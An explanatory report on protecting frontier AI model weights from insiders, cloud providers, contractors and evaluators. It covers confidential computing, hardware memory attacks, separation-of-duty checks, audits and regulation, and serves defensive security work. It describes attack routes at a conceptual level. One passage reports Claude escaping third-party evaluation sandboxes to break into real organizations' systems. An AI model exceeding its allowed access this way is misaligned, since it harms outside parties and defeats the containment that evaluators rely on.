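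## What if the administrator works for a cloud provider or a contractor?

Halyard's permission table covers only its own staff, but Halyard rents its accelerators from a cloud provider. The provider's engineers replace faulty parts and update the software that runs underneath Halyard's workers. On an ordinary rented machine, that software can read the memory of every program above it. An engineer who controls the software can copy the weights from a running worker without a second approval or an entry in Halyard's logs.

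Suppose 300 of the provider's staff could do this, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or losing an account to someone who does. The chance of a theft is then about 3 percent a year. Halyard's two-party rule reduced the risk posed by its own five eligible people to 0.4 percent, so most of the remaining risk comes from people Halyard doesn't employ and whose roles it can't change.

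Contractors and outside evaluators use accounts that Halyard gave them, but they work in offices and on computers that Halyard doesn't run.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In late 2025 a critic accused Anthropic of breaking its own ASL-3 security standard by running Claude in other companies' data centers. The critic reasoned that weights are at most as secure as the company whose machines hold them. In the standard, Anthropic had promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Claude was running in many Amazon and Google data centers, and Microsoft had just joined them. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a team could alter the building's entry records or divert a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared. The critic thought a competent team with unlimited access to the hardware could then extract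 the weights.

The critic didn't expect this to happen, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think it worth attempting within a year at about 6 percent. Others thought that estimate was far too high, because the executives would risk prison and their company's reputation. The critic answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. The critic's main complaint was that Anthropic had promised more in writing than it could deliver.

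Anthropic's staff gave replies that are hard to reconcile. Its deputy security chief wrote that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment without exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. He later pointed to the policy change of May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. A colleague also considered the threat out of scope, because he counted some people at partner companies as insiders. When pressed, he said he meant people with authorized access to the weights, and that the standard did cover attacks by a technician who could touch the machines but lacked that authorization. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

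The policy's wording doesn't match that explanation. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who services those systems. The critic estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, where most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The narrower reading excludes far fewer people, but it means Anthropic is promising protection against everyone else who works in the building.

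The policy covered corporate espionage teams and excluded sophisticated insiders, but didn't specify which group a cloud provider's employee belonged to. The public record doesn't show whether such an employee could take the weights, because Anthropic didn't describe its arrangements with individual providers. The colleague said he would push for clearer wording, but also that he had come to doubt whether the policy should go into so much detail.

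### Confidential inference, step by step

Halyard would prefer not to depend on the honesty of its provider's staff at all. Confidential inference, the subject of the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is designed on the assumption that an attacker controls everything on the rented machine except the hardware-protected memory, called an enclave. The processor also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running program.

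The earlier description of how a worker gets the key to the weights did not explain how the signed evidence is produced. This matters when the machine's operator may be hostile.

1. A loader program, which the provider controls, starts the enclave. The enclave can communicate only through one channel, which runs through the loader.
2. The hardware calculates hashes of the startup software, the operating system and the worker program. These hashes are called measurements, and changing any of the software changes them.
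3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the enclave's public key.
4. If the signature is valid and the measurements match the key policy, Halyard's key service encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key. The loader passes the reply along but can't open it.

An operator who alters the worker to make it copy the weights changes its measurements, so the key service refuses it. If he leaves the worker alone, it runs, but he can't read its memory. Confidential inference doesn't stop him from switching the machine off, so Halyard needs a second provider if it wants protection against being shut down by the first.

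The accelerators also have to be inside the protected area. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own isolation and encryption. With other accelerators, the provider can attach an ordinary one to a protected processor, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight". Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave out the fast links between accelerators, which is a large omission for a company like Halyard, whose model is spread across many accelerators.

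Customers' questions can get the same protection. The customer's software checks the enclave's evidence and then encrypts each question so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Halyard's gateway could no longer read the questions either, so Halyard would have to move its safety classifier into an enclave.

### Who must still be trusted

Confidential inference removes the provider's ordinary administrators from the list of people who can read the weights. Several others remain.

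| Who | What they could still do | What Halyard can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Editors of the key policy | Approve a program of their own | Require a second person for every edit |
| Authors and builders of the worker | Hide code that sends the weights out | Review the source and build it twice |
| Suppliers of outside code in the worker | Pass on a flaw or a back door | Use as little outside code as possible |
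| Whoever runs the key service's machine | Bypass the policy and decrypt the weights | Run the key service somewhere else |
| The chip maker | Leak the key that signs the evidence, or sell flawed chips | Install fixes quickly, and little else |

The key service can check whether a program is on the approved list, but it can't detect malicious code in an approved program. If an approved worker contains a hidden function that writes the weights to the outgoing channel, its evidence will still be valid. The person who approves a measurement therefore needs a way to know what code it represents.

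An intruder in the build system can add code during compilation, so reading the source code isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that anyone can reproduce exactly. Halyard's security team rebuilds the worker on a separate machine, and the approver compares the two measurements before adding either to the list. The key policy must also reject any enclave started in debug mode, since an operator can look inside it.

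Each option for where to run the key service has a drawback. The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use and can often check enclaves' evidence automatically, but it gives the provider access to both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. If Halyard runs the service on its own machine, it has to protect the keys and check the evidence itself, and both are easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels in effect require this, but an enclave without permanent storage can lose its key when it restarts.

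Halyard chooses its own machine. For an unreleased model that testers load once a week, it also follows the paper's suggestion to keep the key service disconnected until somebody needs it. That wouldn't work for the public model, which needs new workers throughout the day.

### Two designs that remove the operator's access

Amazon and Apple both run systems they designed to keep their own staff out. The Nitro System is the hardware and software underneath Amazon's rented machines. Amazon's engineers maintain it through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives them access to a customer's data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple left remote login out of the servers' software, so its engineers can't open a session on a running server even when something goes wrong.

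| | AWS Nitro System | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Programs and data that customers run on Amazon's machines, which may include weights | Requests from users of Apple's devices |
| What an administrator can't do | Log in to the underlying machine or read a customer's memory | Log in to a running server, or keep a request after answering it |
| What an administrator can still do | Stop machines | Stop servers and release new software, which has to appear in a public log |
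| How outsiders can check | A promise in the service terms, a review by the security firm NCC Group, and signed evidence from enclaves | Published software that researchers can inspect, and devices that refuse any server whose software isn't in the log |

The designs differ most in the last row. NCC Group found no gaps in Nitro's design that would undermine Amazon's claims, but its report dates from 2023, and customers have to trust that later versions are as good. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders find restrictions on operators difficult to verify. An iPhone checks the server's evidence before sending each request, and researchers can examine the software that the evidence refers to. However, researchers could miss a flaw in that software, and they still rely on Apple's hardware to report accurately.

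One reply to Anthropic's critic cited Nitro and the NCC report as proof that a technician standing next to a machine can't necessarily access its data. That is a reasonable point about Amazon, but it is weak evidence about Google or Microsoft, whose confidential computing products have different designs.

Halyard wants to protect its weights from the company that runs the machines. Apple's system has a different goal, which is to protect users' questions from the company that runs the model, but Halyard can still copy its idea of a public log. If Halyard publishes the measurement of every approved worker, and its key service rejects any worker whose measurement isn't in the log, nobody can approve a malicious worker without leaving a permanent public trace.

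### Attacks on the hardware itself

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on protected memory, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to the server places a small device between the processor and its memory modules to observe or redirect the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers' equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. Together, the attacks affected widely used products from Intel and AMD.

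WireTap and TEE.fail also report extracting keys that processors use to sign their evidence. An attacker with such a key can reach beyond the machine in front of him by making an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave and asking Halyard's key service to release the weights to it. TEE.fail showed that the evidence for Nvidia's protected accelerators could be abused too.

Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed these products to resist an attacker with physical access to the memory, and that customers should rely on the data center's physical security. This describes the products accurately, but it does little to help a customer who bought them as protection against the people who run the data center. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND wants protected memory at its top two levels to withstand physical attack, which these processors don't do by themselves.

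The attacks support the critic's view that physical access is a serious threat, but they don't show that anyone at a cloud provider could install such a device unnoticed. Halyard can make the extracted keys less useful by registering the individual processors in its provider's building and refusing evidence from all others. A thief could then no longer use a key extracted at home from a used server. The thief would have to tamper with one of Halyard's rented machines, which the provider can guard with locked cages, cameras and a rule that technicians work in pairs. Halyard has to take the provider's word for all three unless it can inspect them.

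### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

A contractor's employee whose account has too many permissions can misuse them without any special equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that a few unauthorized people were also using it.

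Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

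The rest of the story depends on Bloomberg's source. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used his existing access to reach the model and then let others in. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had learned from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* connects the group to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members looked for information about unreleased models. The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attention. These accounts describe people using the model, and none reports that the group copied the weights.

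Shane Fry, technology chief of RunSafe Security, says in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users "reportedly" got in just by changing a model name. He was repeating what he had heard, but his version fits the one from Bloomberg's source. If both are right, the contractor's account gave him access to more models than he was supposed to use, and he only needed to learn Mythos's model name to reach it.

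A model name is easy to guess once somebody knows the pattern. Suppose each of Halyard's model names combines one of five families, one of four sizes and a release date within the past 90 days. That makes 1,800 possible names, which a program can try in half an hour at one per second.

Halyard therefore lists the models that each contractor's account may use. The gateway rejects requests for any other model with the same error whether or not the model exists, so someone who guesses a name correctly can neither use the model nor confirm that it exists. The gateway also raises an alarm when an account requests several unknown names. A shorter token lifetime would have helped less, because the worker's account was still active and could presumably have obtained new tokens.

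The list would not have been enough if the contractor's work had required Mythos. Halyard would also have needed to tie each account to one person and one approved device, so that an employee couldn't share the account with friends. He could still have typed their questions for them, but only under his own name.

### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities in a model often need more access than any contractor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give them "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but doesn't define how much is sufficient. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to be more precise in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their report for RUSI, which had Google's support, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and uses a three-level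 scale.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it helps to find | One of the main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions, answers and basic documentation | Requests that the model should refuse but doesn't | Someone trains an imitation on the answers |
| AL2, grey-box | Also the probabilities behind each word, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Fine-tuning removes the safety training |
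| AL3, white-box | Also the weights, internal calculations and training data | The causes of a behavior | Someone copies the weights |

Evaluators have good reason to ask for the higher access levels. If they can only ask a model questions and read its answers, they can test a limited number of inputs and may misidentify the cause of the behavior they see. But even AL1 has risks, and each higher level adds more.

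The report rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access overall, and access to the infrastructure that runs the model as the hardest to detect and revoke. Stolen credentials and access that outlasts the project increase the danger with every type of access, and Halyard already knows how to reduce both risks. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. They relied partly on expert opinion because companies have disclosed few incidents.

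An evaluator can study a model's weights without taking a copy. In a no-export environment, she logs in to machines that the developer controls, runs her own tools alongside the model and takes out only her results. In February 2023, Meta instead gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model. The full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to recall it.

Suppose an evaluation group wants three weeks to examine the internal calculations of Halyard's next model for signs of deception.

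1. The group states which measurements it needs. Halyard sets up an access point that provides those and nothing else.
2. Halyard checks the group's own security. Each evaluator gets a personal account and a hardware key.
3. Every credential expires at the end of the working day, and the whole grant expires after three weeks.
4. The system records each session, and the network blocks exports other than reviewed results.
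5. When the work ends, both sides go through a checklist to close accounts, look for dormant ones and destroy leftover data.

Most of these measures come from Hurel and colleagues, who make the developer responsible for automatic expiry and treat the closing checklist as a shared responsibility. If Halyard has four such evaluations a year, with eight-hour days and five-day weeks, each evaluator's access is active for 480 hours a year, or about 5 percent of the 8,760 hours it would be active if the account stayed open between projects.

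The evaluators may fairly object that Halyard could use these controls to protect itself from unfavorable findings. It could see from the session records which tests they are running and train the model to pass them, or refuse an extension when they find something alarming on the twentieth day. Halyard therefore has an outside party hold the session records until the results are final, unless theft is suspected, and lets someone outside the product team decide on extensions. Hurel and colleagues also warn that restricting access can prevent evaluators from finding risks.

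The evaluation environment also has to contain the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet from inside a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then broke into the real systems of three organizations. Before an evaluation starts, Halyard and the evaluators agree on which of them is responsible for blocking outgoing connections, and someone from the other party tries to get through the block.

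## How can anyone check that the separation holds?

Halyard tells a bank that nobody who runs its service can alter the audit logs. This could mean that Halyard has a written rule against it, that its systems block anyone who tries, or that the rule has held every day for the past year, including during emergencies and exceptions. A policy document shows only that the rule exists, and a failed attempt to delete a log entry shows only that the system enforces the rule today. To check that the rule held all year, the bank needs a full history of who held which permissions.

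### Testing one rule

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, an older edition of NIST's guide SP 800-53A, describes three methods for assessing the controls in NIST's catalogue: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the system by making it act. NIST kept these methods when it revised the guide in 2022.

| Method | What an assessor does at Halyard | What this could reveal |
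|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the log policy, exports the log store's permission list and checks the retention lock | An access administrator on the list, or a lock that someone can lift |
| Interview | Asks the access administrator how she would correct a wrong entry, and the log custodian who can reset her login | A shared password, or a help desk that can take over the custodian's account |
| Test | Signs in as an access administrator, then tries to delete a harmless entry, overwrite it and join the log store's staff | A permission that works although no document mentions it |

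An assessor who follows the wording of AC-5, the separation of duties control, might check little more than paperwork. According to the NIST discussion reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, enforcement depends on other controls for managing accounts and deciding access requests. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, Halyard's access administrator might have no rights over the logs through her staff account but still own the log store's cloud account through a login she created years ago.

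The bank should also ask how thorough the assessment was. In a related guide for organizations that handle sensitive government information, NIST lets the customer choose the depth and coverage of the assessment. An assessor who only read the policy and one who attempted a deletion on every machine could both accurately report that they had used NIST's methods.

Monthly snapshots of permissions are weak evidence that a rule has held over time. If the access administrator gives herself log rights for two hours, a snapshot taken at a random moment that month has about a 0.3 percent chance of showing them. Halyard therefore gives the assessor every permission change from the past year, along with each use of an emergency account and each approved exception. A program replays the changes in order and lists every period when one person held both powers.

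### A definition that a program can check

To replay the changes, the program needs an exact definition of separation. Suppose a task needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and the company wants at least k people to take part. Separation holds if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them:

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}, for every choice of k − 1 users

Here perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds, ∪ combines sets, and ⊉ means "does not contain all of". Smaller groups need no separate check, because removing a person never adds a permission.

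Stealing Halyard's weights through the bulk-transfer route takes four permissions: to request the weights, approve the request, open the route and confirm the opening. Halyard wants the theft to require at least three people, so n is 4 and k is 3.

| Person | Roles | Request weights | Approve request | Open route | Confirm opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Weight custodian, route approver | Yes | – | – | Yes |
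| Ben | Weight approver, network engineer | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Carla | Weight approver | – | Yes | – | – |
| Dev | Route approver | – | – | – | Yes |

Nobody in the table can approve their own request, so both of Halyard's two-person rules hold. But Ana and Ben together have all four permissions, while the other five pairs each lack at least one. Halyard fixes the problem by moving the network engineer's role from Ben to a fifth person, Emil, so the theft then requires Ana, Emil and a weight approver.

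Checking six pairs is easy, but the work grows quickly. A company with 1,000 staff has 499,500 pairs. If a task should require six people, the program has to check every group of five, and there are about 8.25 trillion of those. At a million groups a second, the check takes 95 days.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Bizri and Tripunitara, 2004) proves that checking whether a system satisfies a separation-of-duty rule is intractable in general (coNP-complete). If someone names a group that breaks the rule, a program can quickly confirm it by combining the group's permissions. Proving that no such group exists is much harder, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Such a method would also solve set covering, the hard problem of deciding whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. In practice, the difficulty comes mostly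 from the number of people the rule requires. When it requires only two, the program just checks each user's permissions separately.

Most companies avoid the large search by making roles mutually exclusive. Halyard can bar anyone from holding more than one of the weight custodian, weight approver and network engineer roles. It then always takes three people to request the weights, approve the request and open the route, whoever joins or leaves. A program can enforce this by counting how many of the three roles each person holds, and would have rejected Ben's second role when somebody assigned it.

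Someone still has to check that the exclusions achieve the original aim. In the journal version of the paper, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri prove that this check is also coNP-complete, even when the exclusions are simple pairs of roles and the aim is only to stop one person from holding everything. But the check doesn't depend on who holds which role, so Halyard needs to repeat it only when it changes the aim, the exclusions or what a role allows. The paper also shows how to run the check with general-purpose logic solvers, which often work well in practice.

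Mutual exclusion fails if one role includes all the permissions for a task. It can also fail later, when an engineer adds a permission to a role and nobody reviews the exclusions. The definition treats permissions as unrelated, but in a cluster the right to create workloads can indirectly grant several others. Halyard therefore runs the check on everything each account can reach. Halyard also has to match accounts to people, because the program would otherwise count one person with two accounts as two users.

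Checking is still difficult in newer kinds of access control. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that checking safety in one such model, next-generation access control, is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every combination, but its running time approaches the worst case on realistic examples of mutual exclusion.

### Certificates and penetration tests

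Most customers can't run these checks on a supplier, so they ask for certificates. In May 2025, Anthropic listed four certificates, all of which required audits. It also described penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the company's systems.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accounting firm tested whether the controls a company described worked over a period, typically several months to a year | Systems and controls outside the description |
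| ISO 27001 | The company has a working process for assessing security risks and choosing controls | Whether those controls would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO 42001 | The company has a similar process for managing its AI systems | Whether a given account can reach the weights |
| CSA STAR Level 2 | An outside assessor compared the company's cloud security with an industry catalogue | Protections specific to model weights |
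| Penetration test | Particular testers did or didn't get in, within an agreed time and scope | Routes they didn't try |

The certificates cover separation of duties to some extent. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* matches NIST's control to sections of the SOC 2 criteria and the guidance that accompanies ISO 27001. But the company decides which systems the audit includes, so Halyard could get a certificate for its customer website while leaving out the research cluster that holds a second copy of the weights. Anthropic's report names its certificates without describing their scope.

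SOC 2 Type 2 comes closest to showing that a rule has held over time, but auditors usually check only a sample. Halyard handles about 1,000 requests for the weights a year. If ten of them skipped approval and the auditor checks 25, the sample has a 78 percent chance of missing all ten. A program could compare all 1,000 requests with the approval records in seconds, so a customer should ask whether the auditor made that comparison.

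A successful penetration test proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that Halyard has an open route to its weights, and that testers would find such a route 60 percent of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that a route exists is still 21 percent. Testers who start outside the company may never reach the internal boundaries that separation of duties is supposed to protect, so Halyard gives its testers an ordinary staff account and asks them to reach the weights from there.

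Anthropic has also had outsiders review the design of its ASL-3 controls for the weights, which is more relevant here than a general certificate. It reported that these reviews led to important suggestions for improvement, but didn't publish the suggestions.

### RAND's security levels

Outsiders can measure a developer's security against the five levels that *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out for AI developers. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last and includes everything in the levels below it. The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building.

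| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs and multifactor sign-in |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware security keys, and logs of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, and interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
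| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, and logs protected by hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

RAND's lowest security level includes least privilege and its third adds multiparty approval, so a company that has both may still be far from the highest level. RAND also warns that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, even a perfect approval system can't protect a forgotten copy of the weights on a server it doesn't control.

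RAND based the levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and on published sources. It found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of the 38 methods in the real world. The experts broadly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They were also split on whether companies must cut the number of people with access down to the low tens. They agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which matter most.

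When RAND scored the feasibility of each attack, it mostly assumed that the victim was an average technology company at about SL1. The scores help a company decide which attacks to prepare for, but they don't measure how much harder an attack becomes once the company has narrowed its permissions or required a second approval.

No developer seems to have publicly claimed to meet a particular RAND security level (SL) by late 2026. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers many of the same attackers as SL3, but it excludes insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights, even though reducing the danger from insiders is a main goal of SL3. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and in August 2026 Anthropic reportedly conceded that no frontier developer was yet secure against nation-states and sophisticated insiders.

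A stolen training method can also help a competitor, and a thief may need only a short conversation to get it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's levels to such knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Its main recommendation is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know a complete method. This applies least privilege to what people know, but a company can't revoke what an employee has already learned.

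### What official rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its security measures, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to the most advanced models unless the weights are public or a more capable model's weights are. The chapter requires a company to:

- authorize only the people and software that need access to the weights, and check the list at least every six months;
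- limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without special protection;
- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights, or who manage access to them.

Someone who has changed jobs could therefore keep unnecessary access for almost six months before a scheduled check finds it. The security appendix doesn't list two-party approval. The chapter does separate duties among executives, so the person who monitors risk must not also run research or products. Companies that follow this arrangement and related ones for oversight and internal audit are presumed to have allocated responsibility properly.

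Each company also chooses which attackers its security must stop, and may replace most listed measures with others that achieve the same aim. It must justify any replacement to the EU's AI Office and describe how far its security matches guidance such as RAND's report. The chapter calls for frequent simulated attacks where the risks justify them. But it asks for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company that rates its own experts highly could avoid them.

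In the United States, NIST is preparing control overlays, selections of controls from its catalogue adapted to a particular use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers. The overlay for developers matters most here because it could turn AC-5 and AC-6 into specific advice about weights and serving policy. NIST (2025) also planned to connect the catalogue's controls to its existing guidance on secure development and misuse.

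NIST wanted to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline for the predictive AI overlay, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments before writing the draft. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed that outline as the latest document when NIST renamed the project in October 2026. NIST says organizations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so even a finished overlay wouldn't by itself oblige Halyard to separate any duties.

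Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The auditor assesses compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Akerman, another law firm, says each company must have a framework that covers the cybersecurity of unreleased weights, among other subjects.

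Law firms' summaries of the Illinois act mention no specific rule on least privilege or two-party approval, so the auditor would learn most from a company that makes precise promises in its framework. If Halyard writes that two people must approve every human request to read the weights, the auditor can look for a request that only one person approved. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", almost any arrangement could pass.

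The law gives auditors a good chance of finding problems if they know where to look. The company must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Their reports must describe any failure to comply, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, but the public gets only a "high-level summary", which the company publishes within 30 days of receiving the report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company still hires the auditor, though, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

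### Do these controls reduce the damage?

The best public evidence comes from incident reviews. The reviews of the Hugging Face and Microsoft intrusions trace in detail how credentials with too much access helped the intruders, which makes them more convincing than general advice. But they can't show that narrower credentials would have stopped the intruders, who might have found another route.

Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, with many failed controls, few successful ones and an unknown share of the most serious attacks. A control that stops an attack early may leave nothing worth reporting, and the most skillful thieves may never be caught. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the operations they know the best-resourced states have carried out.

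Simulated attacks avoid some of these problems, because the testers know what they tried. Anthropic has used them to look for gaps in its controls. Counts of the attempts that reached the weights before and after the company introduced two-party control would be useful, but its May 2025 report doesn't include them.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI developers with and without these controls, and one based on actual thefts would be nearly impossible. Suppose thieves steal model weights each year from 5 percent of ordinary companies but only 2.5 percent of companies with strict separation. Researchers would need about 900 company-years of records in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter assumed that its rules would cover 5 to 15 providers,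 and even with 15 the study would take 120 years.

Halyard can get useful results much sooner by measuring how many staff accounts an intruder could use to reach the weights. It picks 20 accounts at random and gives testers a day with each. If they reach the weights from eight accounts before Halyard trims its permissions and from one afterward, the trimming has probably closed real routes. The test doesn't measure how often thieves take over accounts, or how the testers compare with a foreign intelligence service. Halyard also needs to use the same testers, or equally good ones, both times.

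### How much should developers publish?

Developers have a good reason to withhold details. An attacker could use them to find a system with an unresolved exception, or to identify the five people who approve access and try to bribe them. RAND accepts that companies have security information they can't responsibly share.

Critics can answer with open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. If two-party approval stops working once a thief has read about it, the weakness of the control is a bigger problem than its publication. RAND also points out that one security team's unusual view of the risks could affect people far outside the company. The public can't judge that view without seeing the evidence.

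Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different information. Open design supports publishing the rule that two people must approve access. It doesn't require a company to publish a list of systems where the rule is temporarily off, because that list is closer to a password than to a design. A company can show the list to an auditor or regulator in confidence. The EU code already requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions.

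Halyard publishes figures that don't identify a target: the number of people who can request the weights, the number of forged requests its approvers accepted, the number of open exceptions and the age of the oldest. Its security chief objects that attackers would take a high number of exceptions as a sign that Halyard is worth trying. Halyard gives her 90 days to close them before it publishes the figures.
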